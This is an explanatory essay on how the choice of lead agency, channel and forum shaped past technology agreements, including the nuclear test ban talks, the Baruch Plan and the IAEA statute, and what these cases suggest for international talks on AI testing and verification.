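# Which negotiating venues have produced workable technology agreements, and what this means for talks on AI

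## What a negotiating venue is and how to judge its results

A negotiating venue is the combination of lead agency, channel and forum that states use to negotiate. The lead agency is the government body that heads a state's delegation and drafts its positions, such as a foreign ministry or a trade department. The channel is the line of contact between governments, which may be a formal delegation, a leader's envoy or a link between two militaries. The forum is the body or meeting where the talks take place, with its own members and decision-making rule.

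Since 1945, governments have negotiated over dangerous technologies in very different venues. Dozens of states negotiated the ban on chemical weapons at a conference in Geneva, while the United States and the Soviet Union settled the first limits on their nuclear missiles partly through private conversations between a White House adviser and an ambassador. Some talks produced agreements that still operate, and others ran for years without result. Governments are now beginning to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), including how to test powerful models before companies release them, and they again have to decide which agency leads, how the sides communicate and where they meet. It is hard to establish whether such choices shaped the earlier results or only reflected what governments already wanted.

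### Agency, channel and forum

A venue can change a result because it affects who takes part, which issues negotiators can trade against each other, and who can block an agreement. Suppose, for example, that two states, Arland and Belmark, make machines that print DNA to order, and both fear that someone will use one to build a virus.

If Arland's health ministry leads, biologists write the draft, which contains a good list of sequences that no machine may print. But the health ministry has nothing to offer that Belmark wants. The trade ministry could offer easier export licences in return, which brings a deal within reach, but it also listens to the machine makers, so the list may shrink. The channel matters too, because a formal delegation has to clear each concession with several ministries at home, any of which can hold it up. The president's envoy can settle the matter over dinner, but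 perhaps without knowing which sequences are dangerous. If the forum is a meeting of the two states, only Arland or Belmark can refuse, but in a conference of sixty states that decides by consensus, a state that makes no such machines can hold up the agreement until someone promises it cheap vaccines.

The envoy in this example might work through a back channel, a secret line between leaders' close aides that runs alongside the official talks. The danger is an expertise-authority gap, in which no one who understands the technology has the authority to commit the state.

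Talks over plant genetic resources (seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them) went much like the trade-ministry version. Raustiala and Victor traced how these resources went from common property to owned property during the twentieth century in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). At least five international institutions had rules on the subject, and none ranked above the others. Raustiala and Victor called such a set of partially overlapping institutions with no hierarchy a regime complex. When several forums can take up an issue, states look for the one that favours them, which is called forum shopping. They expect the amount of forum shopping to depend on how hard a forum is to enter, who its members are and what other issues it handles.

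In 1983, developing countries used their majority at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, which is open to all states, to declare plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), because there it could tie access to its market, which developing countries wanted, to stronger patent rights. Developing countries then used the negotiations on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity to demand a share of the profits from genetic resources.

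The WTO and the biodiversity convention have broadly the same member states, yet their rules on intellectual property diverged, and the convention's rules partly undercut those of the WTO. Raustiala and Victor attribute this to the different ministries that spoke for the same governments, with environment ministries dominating the biodiversity talks and trade and finance ministries the WTO. This is good evidence that the interest a state expresses depends on which agency represents it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the lead agency, because campaign groups had access to the biodiversity talks and hardly any to the trade talks, the issues available for trading were different, and the United States never ratified the biodiversity convention. The lead agency, campaign groups' access and the issues available for trading may often vary together, since *Forum Shopping in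 the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) counts the specialisation of government agencies among the reasons why states shop for forums.

### The Geneva disarmament conference

States have negotiated much of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control in one forum in Geneva, which has changed its name and size several times.

| Period | Name | Members |
|---|---|---|
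| 1960 | Ten-Nation Disarmament Committee | 10 |
| 1962–1969 | Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) | 18 |
| 1969–1978 | Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) | 26, then 31 from 1975 |
| 1979–1983 | Committee on Disarmament | 40 |
| Since 1984 | Conference on Disarmament | 65 today |

The ENDC was renamed the CCD in 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired it under both names, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. This arrangement ended in January 1979, when members began to take the chair for a month each in alphabetical order, starting with Algeria, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Disarmament* (1979). The Conference on Disarmament meets on UN premises and reports to the General Assembly every year, but it is not a UN organ, and it sets its own agenda and rules.

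Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament's rules of procedure reads: "The Conference shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus." In practice, any member can block a decision, and members apply the rule to procedure as well as to treaties. Each January they must agree on a new programme of work before negotiations can start. In 1998 a group began work on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. It had three weeks before the annual session closed, and the next year members could not agree to reconvene it.

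*Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (Cartagena, 2019), written by a Spanish diplomat who served there, offers an explanation for why the forum produced any agreements. For most of the Cold War, the body was multilateral mainly in form. The two superpowers settled a matter between themselves, their allies followed, and the wider membership adjusted details. In August 1975, for example, the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, such as changing the weather as a weapon. The General Assembly adopted the convention the following year.

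That discipline ended when the Soviet bloc dissolved. India and Iran blocked the nuclear test ban in 1996. That same year the conference admitted 23 states, including Iraq, which was then under UN sanctions. The United States insisted that the new members first promise not to use the rules to obstruct the work, but for most of them the promise lapsed after two years. Members also began to practise linkage, refusing to start talks on one subject unless talks on another began in parallel. Cartagena argues that consensus can speed a negotiation when states want agreement, because it gives each of them a part in the result, but can stop one when they compete, because it protects whatever already exists.

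### Five questions for every case

The number of treaties a forum produces is a poor measure of its value. The Geneva conference concluded none between 1979 and the early 1990s, but its members spent much of that time negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. A signed agreement is also little evidence of success by itself. Raustiala and Victor observed that broad talks with a public deadline tended to reach agreement even when views conflicted, by adopting wording vague enough to postpone the dispute. It is better to judge a forum by whether its outcomes are workable, and five questions test this.

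1. Was the agreement concluded? An agreement can be a treaty, but also a political understanding or a joint list of controlled goods.
2. Does it operate? Inspectors inspect, officials exchange the data they promised, someone answers the hotline.
3. Are the states that matter inside it? These are the states that have the technology or could soon get it. France and China, both emerging nuclear powers, took no part in the ENDC's work in the 1960s, which limited what any text from that body could achieve.
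4. Can compliance be checked, or do the parties observe the agreement anyway? Checking by agreed means is verification.
5. Has it survived changes of government and of technology?

The fourth question has two parts because not every agreement needs inspectors. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Just over half contained provisions for monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent gave intergovernmental organisations a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Koremenos attributes such differences to the problem that states are trying to solve. In an enforcement problem, each party gains if it cheats while the rest comply, so the parties have reason to accept outside monitoring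 and punishment. In a distribution problem, the parties disagree over which rule to adopt, as with technical standards, but nobody gains by departing from the rule once it is chosen.

The same sample is a reason not to read the fifth question too strictly. The typical agreement has a fixed term, and the average one has a withdrawal clause. An agreement that expires on schedule has not failed if the parties renew or replace it. The test should be whether someone can adapt the agreement when the technology changes. One way to allow this is to create a standing body, which is a permanent commission or organisation that handles disputes and updates after signature. The average agreement in the sample does not create an intergovernmental body of any kind.

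Agreements on testing or releasing an AI model could fall anywhere on this range. The lightest is an incident channel, an agreed line for warning another government quickly of a dangerous event. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). States could also agree on common methods for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release, and on who runs the tests and sees the results. They could go further and make release conditional on passing, or limit the training of new models. At the far end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research itself, as the last stage of a process that starts with confidence-building and transparency. A common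 test method is much like a technical standard, but a promise to hold back a model that a rival might release is an enforcement problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. Most proposals for checking such promises concern frontier systems, the highly capable general-purpose models that are the focus of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

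### Why a venue may not deserve the credit

States choose venues partly according to whether they already want a deal. A president who is set on an agreement sends a trusted aide with authority to make concessions. A government that would rather talk than agree can leave the subject to a large conference with a consensus rule, where somebody is likely to object. So even if agreements are more common where envoys negotiated, the envoys may have contributed very little. This selection problem affects every comparison between venues.

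Political scientists met the same difficulty when they asked whether treaties change what states do. States generally comply with treaties, and some scholars had concluded that punishment is seldom necessary. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) challenges that conclusion with the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, yet she counts as few wrong notes there as in a neighbouring district, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

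Downs and colleagues therefore asked how deep an agreement goes, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two states with tariffs of 100 percent, each tempted to cheat on a mutual cut. A threat to suspend cooperation deters cheating only if the loss during the suspension, discounted because it lies in the future, is at least as large as the immediate gain from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a two-period suspension is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can protect a cut of at most 37.19 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relation between depth and enforcement matters for judging venues. A forum can pass all five tests even if its members attempt only easy things, so judging a venue also requires considering the depth of its agreements.

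Researchers still disagree about how much of the good record is due to selection. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) raised the possibility that states comply because of the conditions that led them to sign, and not because the commitment binds them. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that the bias is real but answered that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still constrain them later. Thirteen quantitative studies of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons reached differing results, according to a summary reproduced in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. There are far fewer negotiations than states, so statistics will not settle the question for venues.

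Comparing the same issue across venues, or different issues in the same venue, helps show how much a venue affects results. In 1996, Australia took the test-ban text that had been blocked in Geneva to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. The text and the governments' positions had barely changed, so the different decision rule probably accounts for the adoption. Geneva's members, working under consensus in both cases, reached agreement on chemical weapons but not on material for nuclear weapons, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain the failure to agree on nuclear material.

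Neither comparison is an experiment. People move an issue for a reason, often because they want a result that is becoming less likely, and a forum that keeps its rule may still double its membership. Koremenos (2009), in an earlier working paper on the same project, had one group of coders judge what problem each agreement had to solve and a separate group record its design, so that knowing the solution could not influence the account of the problem. Someone writing a case history of a negotiation can take a similar precaution by first establishing, from documents of the time, what each government wanted before it chose the venue, and only then looking at how the talks ended.

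## Nuclear test bans in Geneva, Moscow and the United Nations

Nuclear testing allows an unusually direct comparison of venues, because the same governments took the same issue to one forum after another. Between 1958 and 1996 they discussed it at a conference of scientists, a three-power conference, the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, a special mission to Moscow, the Conference on Disarmament and the UN General Assembly. These talks produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which also bans underground tests but has never entered into force.

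Public demand for a ban grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers expected, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Tests in the air were easy to detect from their debris. Deep underground tests could be detected only by their seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, and the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes dominated the talks for five years.

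### What the scientists agreed in 1958

In the spring of 1958 President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed that experts should study how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a treaty. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Washington expected the experts to find out whether a ban was feasible, while Moscow thought they were working out the details of a ban that would follow anyway. The Americans therefore sent physicists, led by James Fisk, with three fairly junior State Department observers, but the Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

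The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. They accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, some rock moves inwards, so the ground drops first at some stations. The method requires clear recordings from several stations, so a network needs more stations to detect smaller explosions.

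The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, with the threshold raised to five kilotons, and both sides accepted. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that remained unidentified. The Soviets expected about 20 of these a year and the Americans about 100. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year and open negotiations.

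The technical agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 two underground explosions in an American test series, Hardtack II, gave usable seismic data. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude and lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. If an explosion of a given size makes a weaker signal, many more earthquakes resemble it. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the agreed network would reach its 90 percent target only at about 20 kilotons. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a state could muffle an explosion up to 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavity. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade one.

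Some of the new estimates were badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The number turned out to be about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what a network could detect. He also apparently relied on the relation

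m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

where m is seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. By this formula a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Measurements at what became the main Soviet test site later gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so that the same magnitude there corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. An explosion at the Soviet site was much easier to detect than the Americans believed.

Soviet scientists had correctly challenged the American earthquake figures, but according to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had classified the underlying work so highly that several years passed before a review found the error. A joint technical body with access to the data would probably have found it sooner. Its experts could have estimated the smallest explosion a network would detect, but deciding whether that was good enough for a treaty would still have been a political judgement.

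### The dispute over inspections

The three nuclear powers opened their conference on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and spent the first three weeks arguing about the agenda. The more serious dispute was over inspections, because the Soviets wanted a veto over each one. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed annual number of inspections, which would make voting on each one unnecessary, and from then on the two sides bargained over the number.

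The negotiators came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted on condition that these smaller tests also stop for a time. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of this moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

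The table shows how many inspections per year on Soviet territory each side offered or demanded, as reported by Burr and Montford and by Richards and Zavales.

| Period | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1959 | Every unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| 1960 | About 20 | 3, from July |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12, no figure given | None |
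| December 1962 – January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No figure put forward | None |

The three-power conference ended in January 1962, after the Soviet Union and then the United States had resumed testing. In March the talks moved to the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), where eight non-aligned states joined five from each bloc. The larger membership did not bring the two sides closer to agreement. The non-aligned states suggested that an international commission should decide which events to inspect, but the Western powers refused. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, a comprehensive ban with inspections and a partial ban that allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected both.

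The number of inspections meant different things to the two sides, which made even the small gap between three and eight hard to close. American officials wanted to inspect enough suspicious events to deter cheating. Khrushchev regarded any inspector as a spy, with some reason, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. His Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a comprehensive ban, and a treaty with five inspections might well have failed in Washington even if Moscow had accepted it.

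Informal contacts added to the confusion. In the autumn of 1962 Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had two private conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December to accept this "offer". Dean insisted, and his aide confirmed, that he had mentioned eight to ten, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department Office of the Historian summary covering the official record for the Kennedy years. But Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure.

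William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), tried again in talks with Soviet representatives in New York in January 1963. Carl Kaysen, who was a deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser during the talks, told the Boston broadcaster GBH in 1986 that Foster's formal instructions specified seven inspections and that he held to that number. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle for five. The difference between seven and five probably did not matter, because the Soviets would discuss only two or three.

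### Ten days in Moscow

In the spring of 1963 Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged secret letters about the next step. The magazine editor Norman Cousins had also been meeting Khrushchev privately to find a way past the inspection dispute. The leaders agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University on 10 June and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Few officials in Washington had known of either decision beforehand.

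Kennedy chose Averell Harriman, an under secretary of state who had dealt with Khrushchev before, rather than the head of ACDA. Nine people travelled with him, according to the editors' notes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963). They included Kaysen from the White House, the Pentagon's general counsel, State Department specialists on Europe, several ACDA officials and one seismologist, Frank Press. Britain sent its science minister, Lord Hailsham, with instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on a partial ban.

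Under his instructions, dated 10 July, Harriman was to seek a comprehensive ban and, failing that, to accept one covering the atmosphere, space and under water. He was also to keep the treaty separate from a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and to sound out Khrushchev about China's nuclear programme. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted him to be able to conclude a partial ban "on the spot".

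The negotiators settled the scope of the treaty in a single meeting. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. Harriman and Hailsham stated for the record that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban, then agreed to discuss a partial one. The Americans tried to arrange for Press to meet Soviet seismologists, but the Soviets said they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

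Over the following days Harriman, Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worked from the draft partial test ban that the West had presented in Geneva the previous August. The Americans gave up a clause that would have permitted peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviets accepted a clause on withdrawal. At a White House meeting on 18 July, Under Secretary of State George Ball warned that the Senate might reject a treaty with Moscow's loosely worded withdrawal clause, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. The final text lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

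Kennedy supervised the talks closely, and the State Department restricted the circulation of the cables. On 23 July he insisted on his own wording for the communiqué's paragraph on the non-aggression pact, although Harriman favored accommodating the Russians because they had stopped making the treaty depend on the pact. Kennedy's advisers judged that Moscow wanted the treaty too much to break off the talks. But when they drafted a telegram telling Harriman to raise the wartime use of nuclear weapons, Kennedy added a sentence allowing him to leave it out if it would seriously complicate his task, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. Harriman had far more freedom than Foster had in January because he could get decisions from the president within a day, and sometimes permission to ignore them.

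The three negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after the first meeting. Their governments signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### What the narrower treaty left out

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which greatly benefited public health. It has no verification provisions because each side could detect tests in the air with its own instruments. It has also lasted more than sixty years, and by those measures it is a workable agreement.

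The treaty did not slow the arms race much. Over the next three decades, six states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, according to Richards and Zavales. The treaty helped make such tests routine, because the Joint Chiefs made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, had hoped for a comprehensive ban and saw the treaty as only a partial victory, according to a library summary of his *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*.

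France and China did not join the treaty. Kennedy hinted to President de Gaulle that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle replied that he could not accept help with conditions on how France used its weapons. France went on to conduct 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. This was a serious failure by Kennedy's own standard, because one of his main reasons for wanting a ban was to stop China. It was also a consequence of the venue, because neither country took part in the talks, so they could not block the treaty and nobody could bargain with them there.

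### Did the Moscow channel make the deal?

Formal talks in Geneva failed for five years and a presidential envoy, Harriman, then succeeded in ten days, but the main concession came before he arrived. Almost two weeks earlier, in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev offered a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and water, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests. Officials in Washington took a partial ban seriously as the mission's likely result only after that speech, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a paper from the files of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Harriman himself had not been optimistic in mid-June.

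The rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders into an agreement. The crisis may well have made Kennedy and Khrushchev want a treaty, but it does not explain why they got one in July 1963. Seaborg, who drew on Harriman's records as well as his own, dates the growth of trust between them from the peaceful end of the crisis. Their letters in its last days mention a test ban, and in June 1963 they agreed to install a hotline. But the inspection talks broke down three months after the crisis, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring.

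Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors, and the two sides probably could not have agreed in 1963 otherwise. But the West had offered narrower bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had refused each time. The text that Gromyko accepted in Moscow was almost the same as the one his government had rejected in Geneva eleven months earlier. So neither what the treaty covered nor how it was worded explains why Soviet policy changed.

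Harriman himself thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would stand alone in refusing. He offered this as a tentative theory in a telegram of 18 July, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow that month, quarrelling bitterly with its hosts, so the theory fits the timing better than an explanation based on the missile crisis. However, the evidence comes mostly from American observers guessing at Soviet motives.

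The channel still contributed something. The leaders' private letters produced the decision to meet when the Geneva committee had nothing new to discuss. In Moscow, Harriman kept the non-aggression pact out of the treaty, and a wider forum would have given the pact's supporters more chances to link the two. Duncan Wilson, a British official who reported on the talks, called Harriman the great man of the meeting, though he thought Gromyko's performance the most "professional", as Barnett noted in *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*. Geneva also deserves some credit. The Moscow talks were short because they drew on nearly a decade of earlier deliberation, according to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats. Once Khrushchev had made his offer, the ENDC could probably have produced a similar treaty, but more slowly and with a greater risk of disruption by something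 like another U-2 incident.

### The comprehensive ban and the vote in New York

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. A comprehensive ban still took almost thirty more years, which suggests that detection was never the only obstacle. The nuclear powers wanted to keep testing and became willing to stop only around the end of the Cold War.

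Negotiations began at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994, under a mandate that the General Assembly had supported unanimously. They sped up after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, but China and France strained them by announcing that they needed more tests first (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). By the summer of 1996 the conference had a nearly finished text that all five recognised nuclear powers could accept.

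India could not accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it argued that they could keep improving their weapons without test explosions. It objected even more strongly to the rule that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it. All 44 had taken part in the work of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain had pressed for a rule that would keep the treaty from binding them until it also bound India, Pakistan and Israel. India had already announced that it would not sign, and it saw the rule as an attempt to coerce it. In August 1996 it used the conference's consensus rule to stop it from adopting the text or even forwarding it to the UN General Assembly in New York.

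Australia then submitted the text to the General Assembly as a national proposal, which any member may do. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five states abstaining.

Moving the treaty from Geneva to the United Nations got around India's veto over its adoption, but India could still block its entry into force. Australia had to present the Geneva text unchanged, because changing any part of it would have invited other states to seek changes of their own, so the clause India objected to stayed in. That clause was meant to bring in the states that mattered most, but it lets any of the 44 states it covers keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down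 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Support elsewhere is almost universal. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. It has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, by coincidence the same total that the experts proposed in 1958. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the sea and sample the air for radioactive particles. The system operates provisionally and performs better than the negotiators expected, said Daryl Kimball, who heads a group that campaigns for the treaty, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In August 2026 the European Union urged further ratifications while growing funding shortages threatened the monitoring,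 according to The Brussels Times's *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev quarrelled over, but they cannot begin until it enters into force. This matters for very small explosions. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring data from that day are inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Apart from North Korea, which last tested in 2017, no state has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998, so the ban has had considerable effect without legal force. But that restraint depends on national moratoriums, which each government can end on its own.

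## International control of nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Controlling nuclear energy is harder than banning test explosions, because a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Governments negotiated over this problem in three venues between 1946 and 1968. The first, a United Nations commission, produced no agreement. A small group in Washington then drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Later, the two chairmen of the Geneva disarmament conference produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that they comply.

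### The Baruch Plan

The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members: Canada and the eleven states on the Security Council. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), the Soviet Union had agreed to the commission on condition that it work under the direction of the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked for the agency for more than twenty years.

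The American position came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power project. The committee concluded in March 1946 that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear industries that governments ran for themselves. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any such plant in other hands would be a violation, whatever the government intended to do with it.

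Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the proposal to the commission on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority should control uranium from the mine onwards, manage the dangerous plants, and license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The authority alone would do research on atomic explosives, since it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

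Baruch added a demand that violators be punished, telling the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its bomb programme under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

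On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Even without a veto, the majority would have achieved very little, because the authority was supposed to run mines and reactors on Soviet territory and a vote in New York could not give it control of them.

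In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes. Fischer likens this system to the one the NPT later adopted, except that the Soviet system would have covered the superpowers too. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. The commission stopped work at the end of 1949, after some 200 sessions, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

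Another forum would probably not have done better. According to the University of Maryland's guide to Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin had ordered a bomb programme in August 1945, and he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Washington was also hedging. While the commission debated, Congress passed a law that forbade sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed, so Baruch was offering things that his government could not deliver without new legislation. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had advised President Truman in September 1945 to approach Moscow directly, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a group of nations seriously. Truman did not do so, and Fischer doubts that Stalin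 would have responded.

### Eight states, then twelve, then eighty-two

By 1953 both superpowers could hide weapons in too many places for anyone to verify their abolition, and American policy turned to a smaller aim. In December President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The Soviets answered that states should renounce nuclear weapons first. Foreign Minister Molotov also objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. An American official later recalled that the best reply he and his colleagues had was that "ways could be found" to prevent this.

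On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Early in 1955 it began drafting a statute in Washington with Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The eight planned to agree on a text and set up the agency before inviting other countries.

In July 1955 the Soviet Union decided to join the talks after all. The American threat to go ahead without it may have helped, because staying out would have left Moscow without influence over an agency that many developing countries wanted. Stalin's death two years earlier probably mattered more. Fischer considers such an agreement inconceivable during Stalin's last years.

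The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the original eight states in February 1956, and the twelve finished their draft in eight weeks. They kept most of the existing structure, but the newcomers won some changes. India devised the formula that still determines who sits on the agency's Board of Governors. It divides the world into regions and reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region. This suited the drafting states, because nine of the twelve could expect seats that were permanent in practice. The Soviet Union secured a rule that the agency must refer questions of international security to the Security Council, and so kept the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

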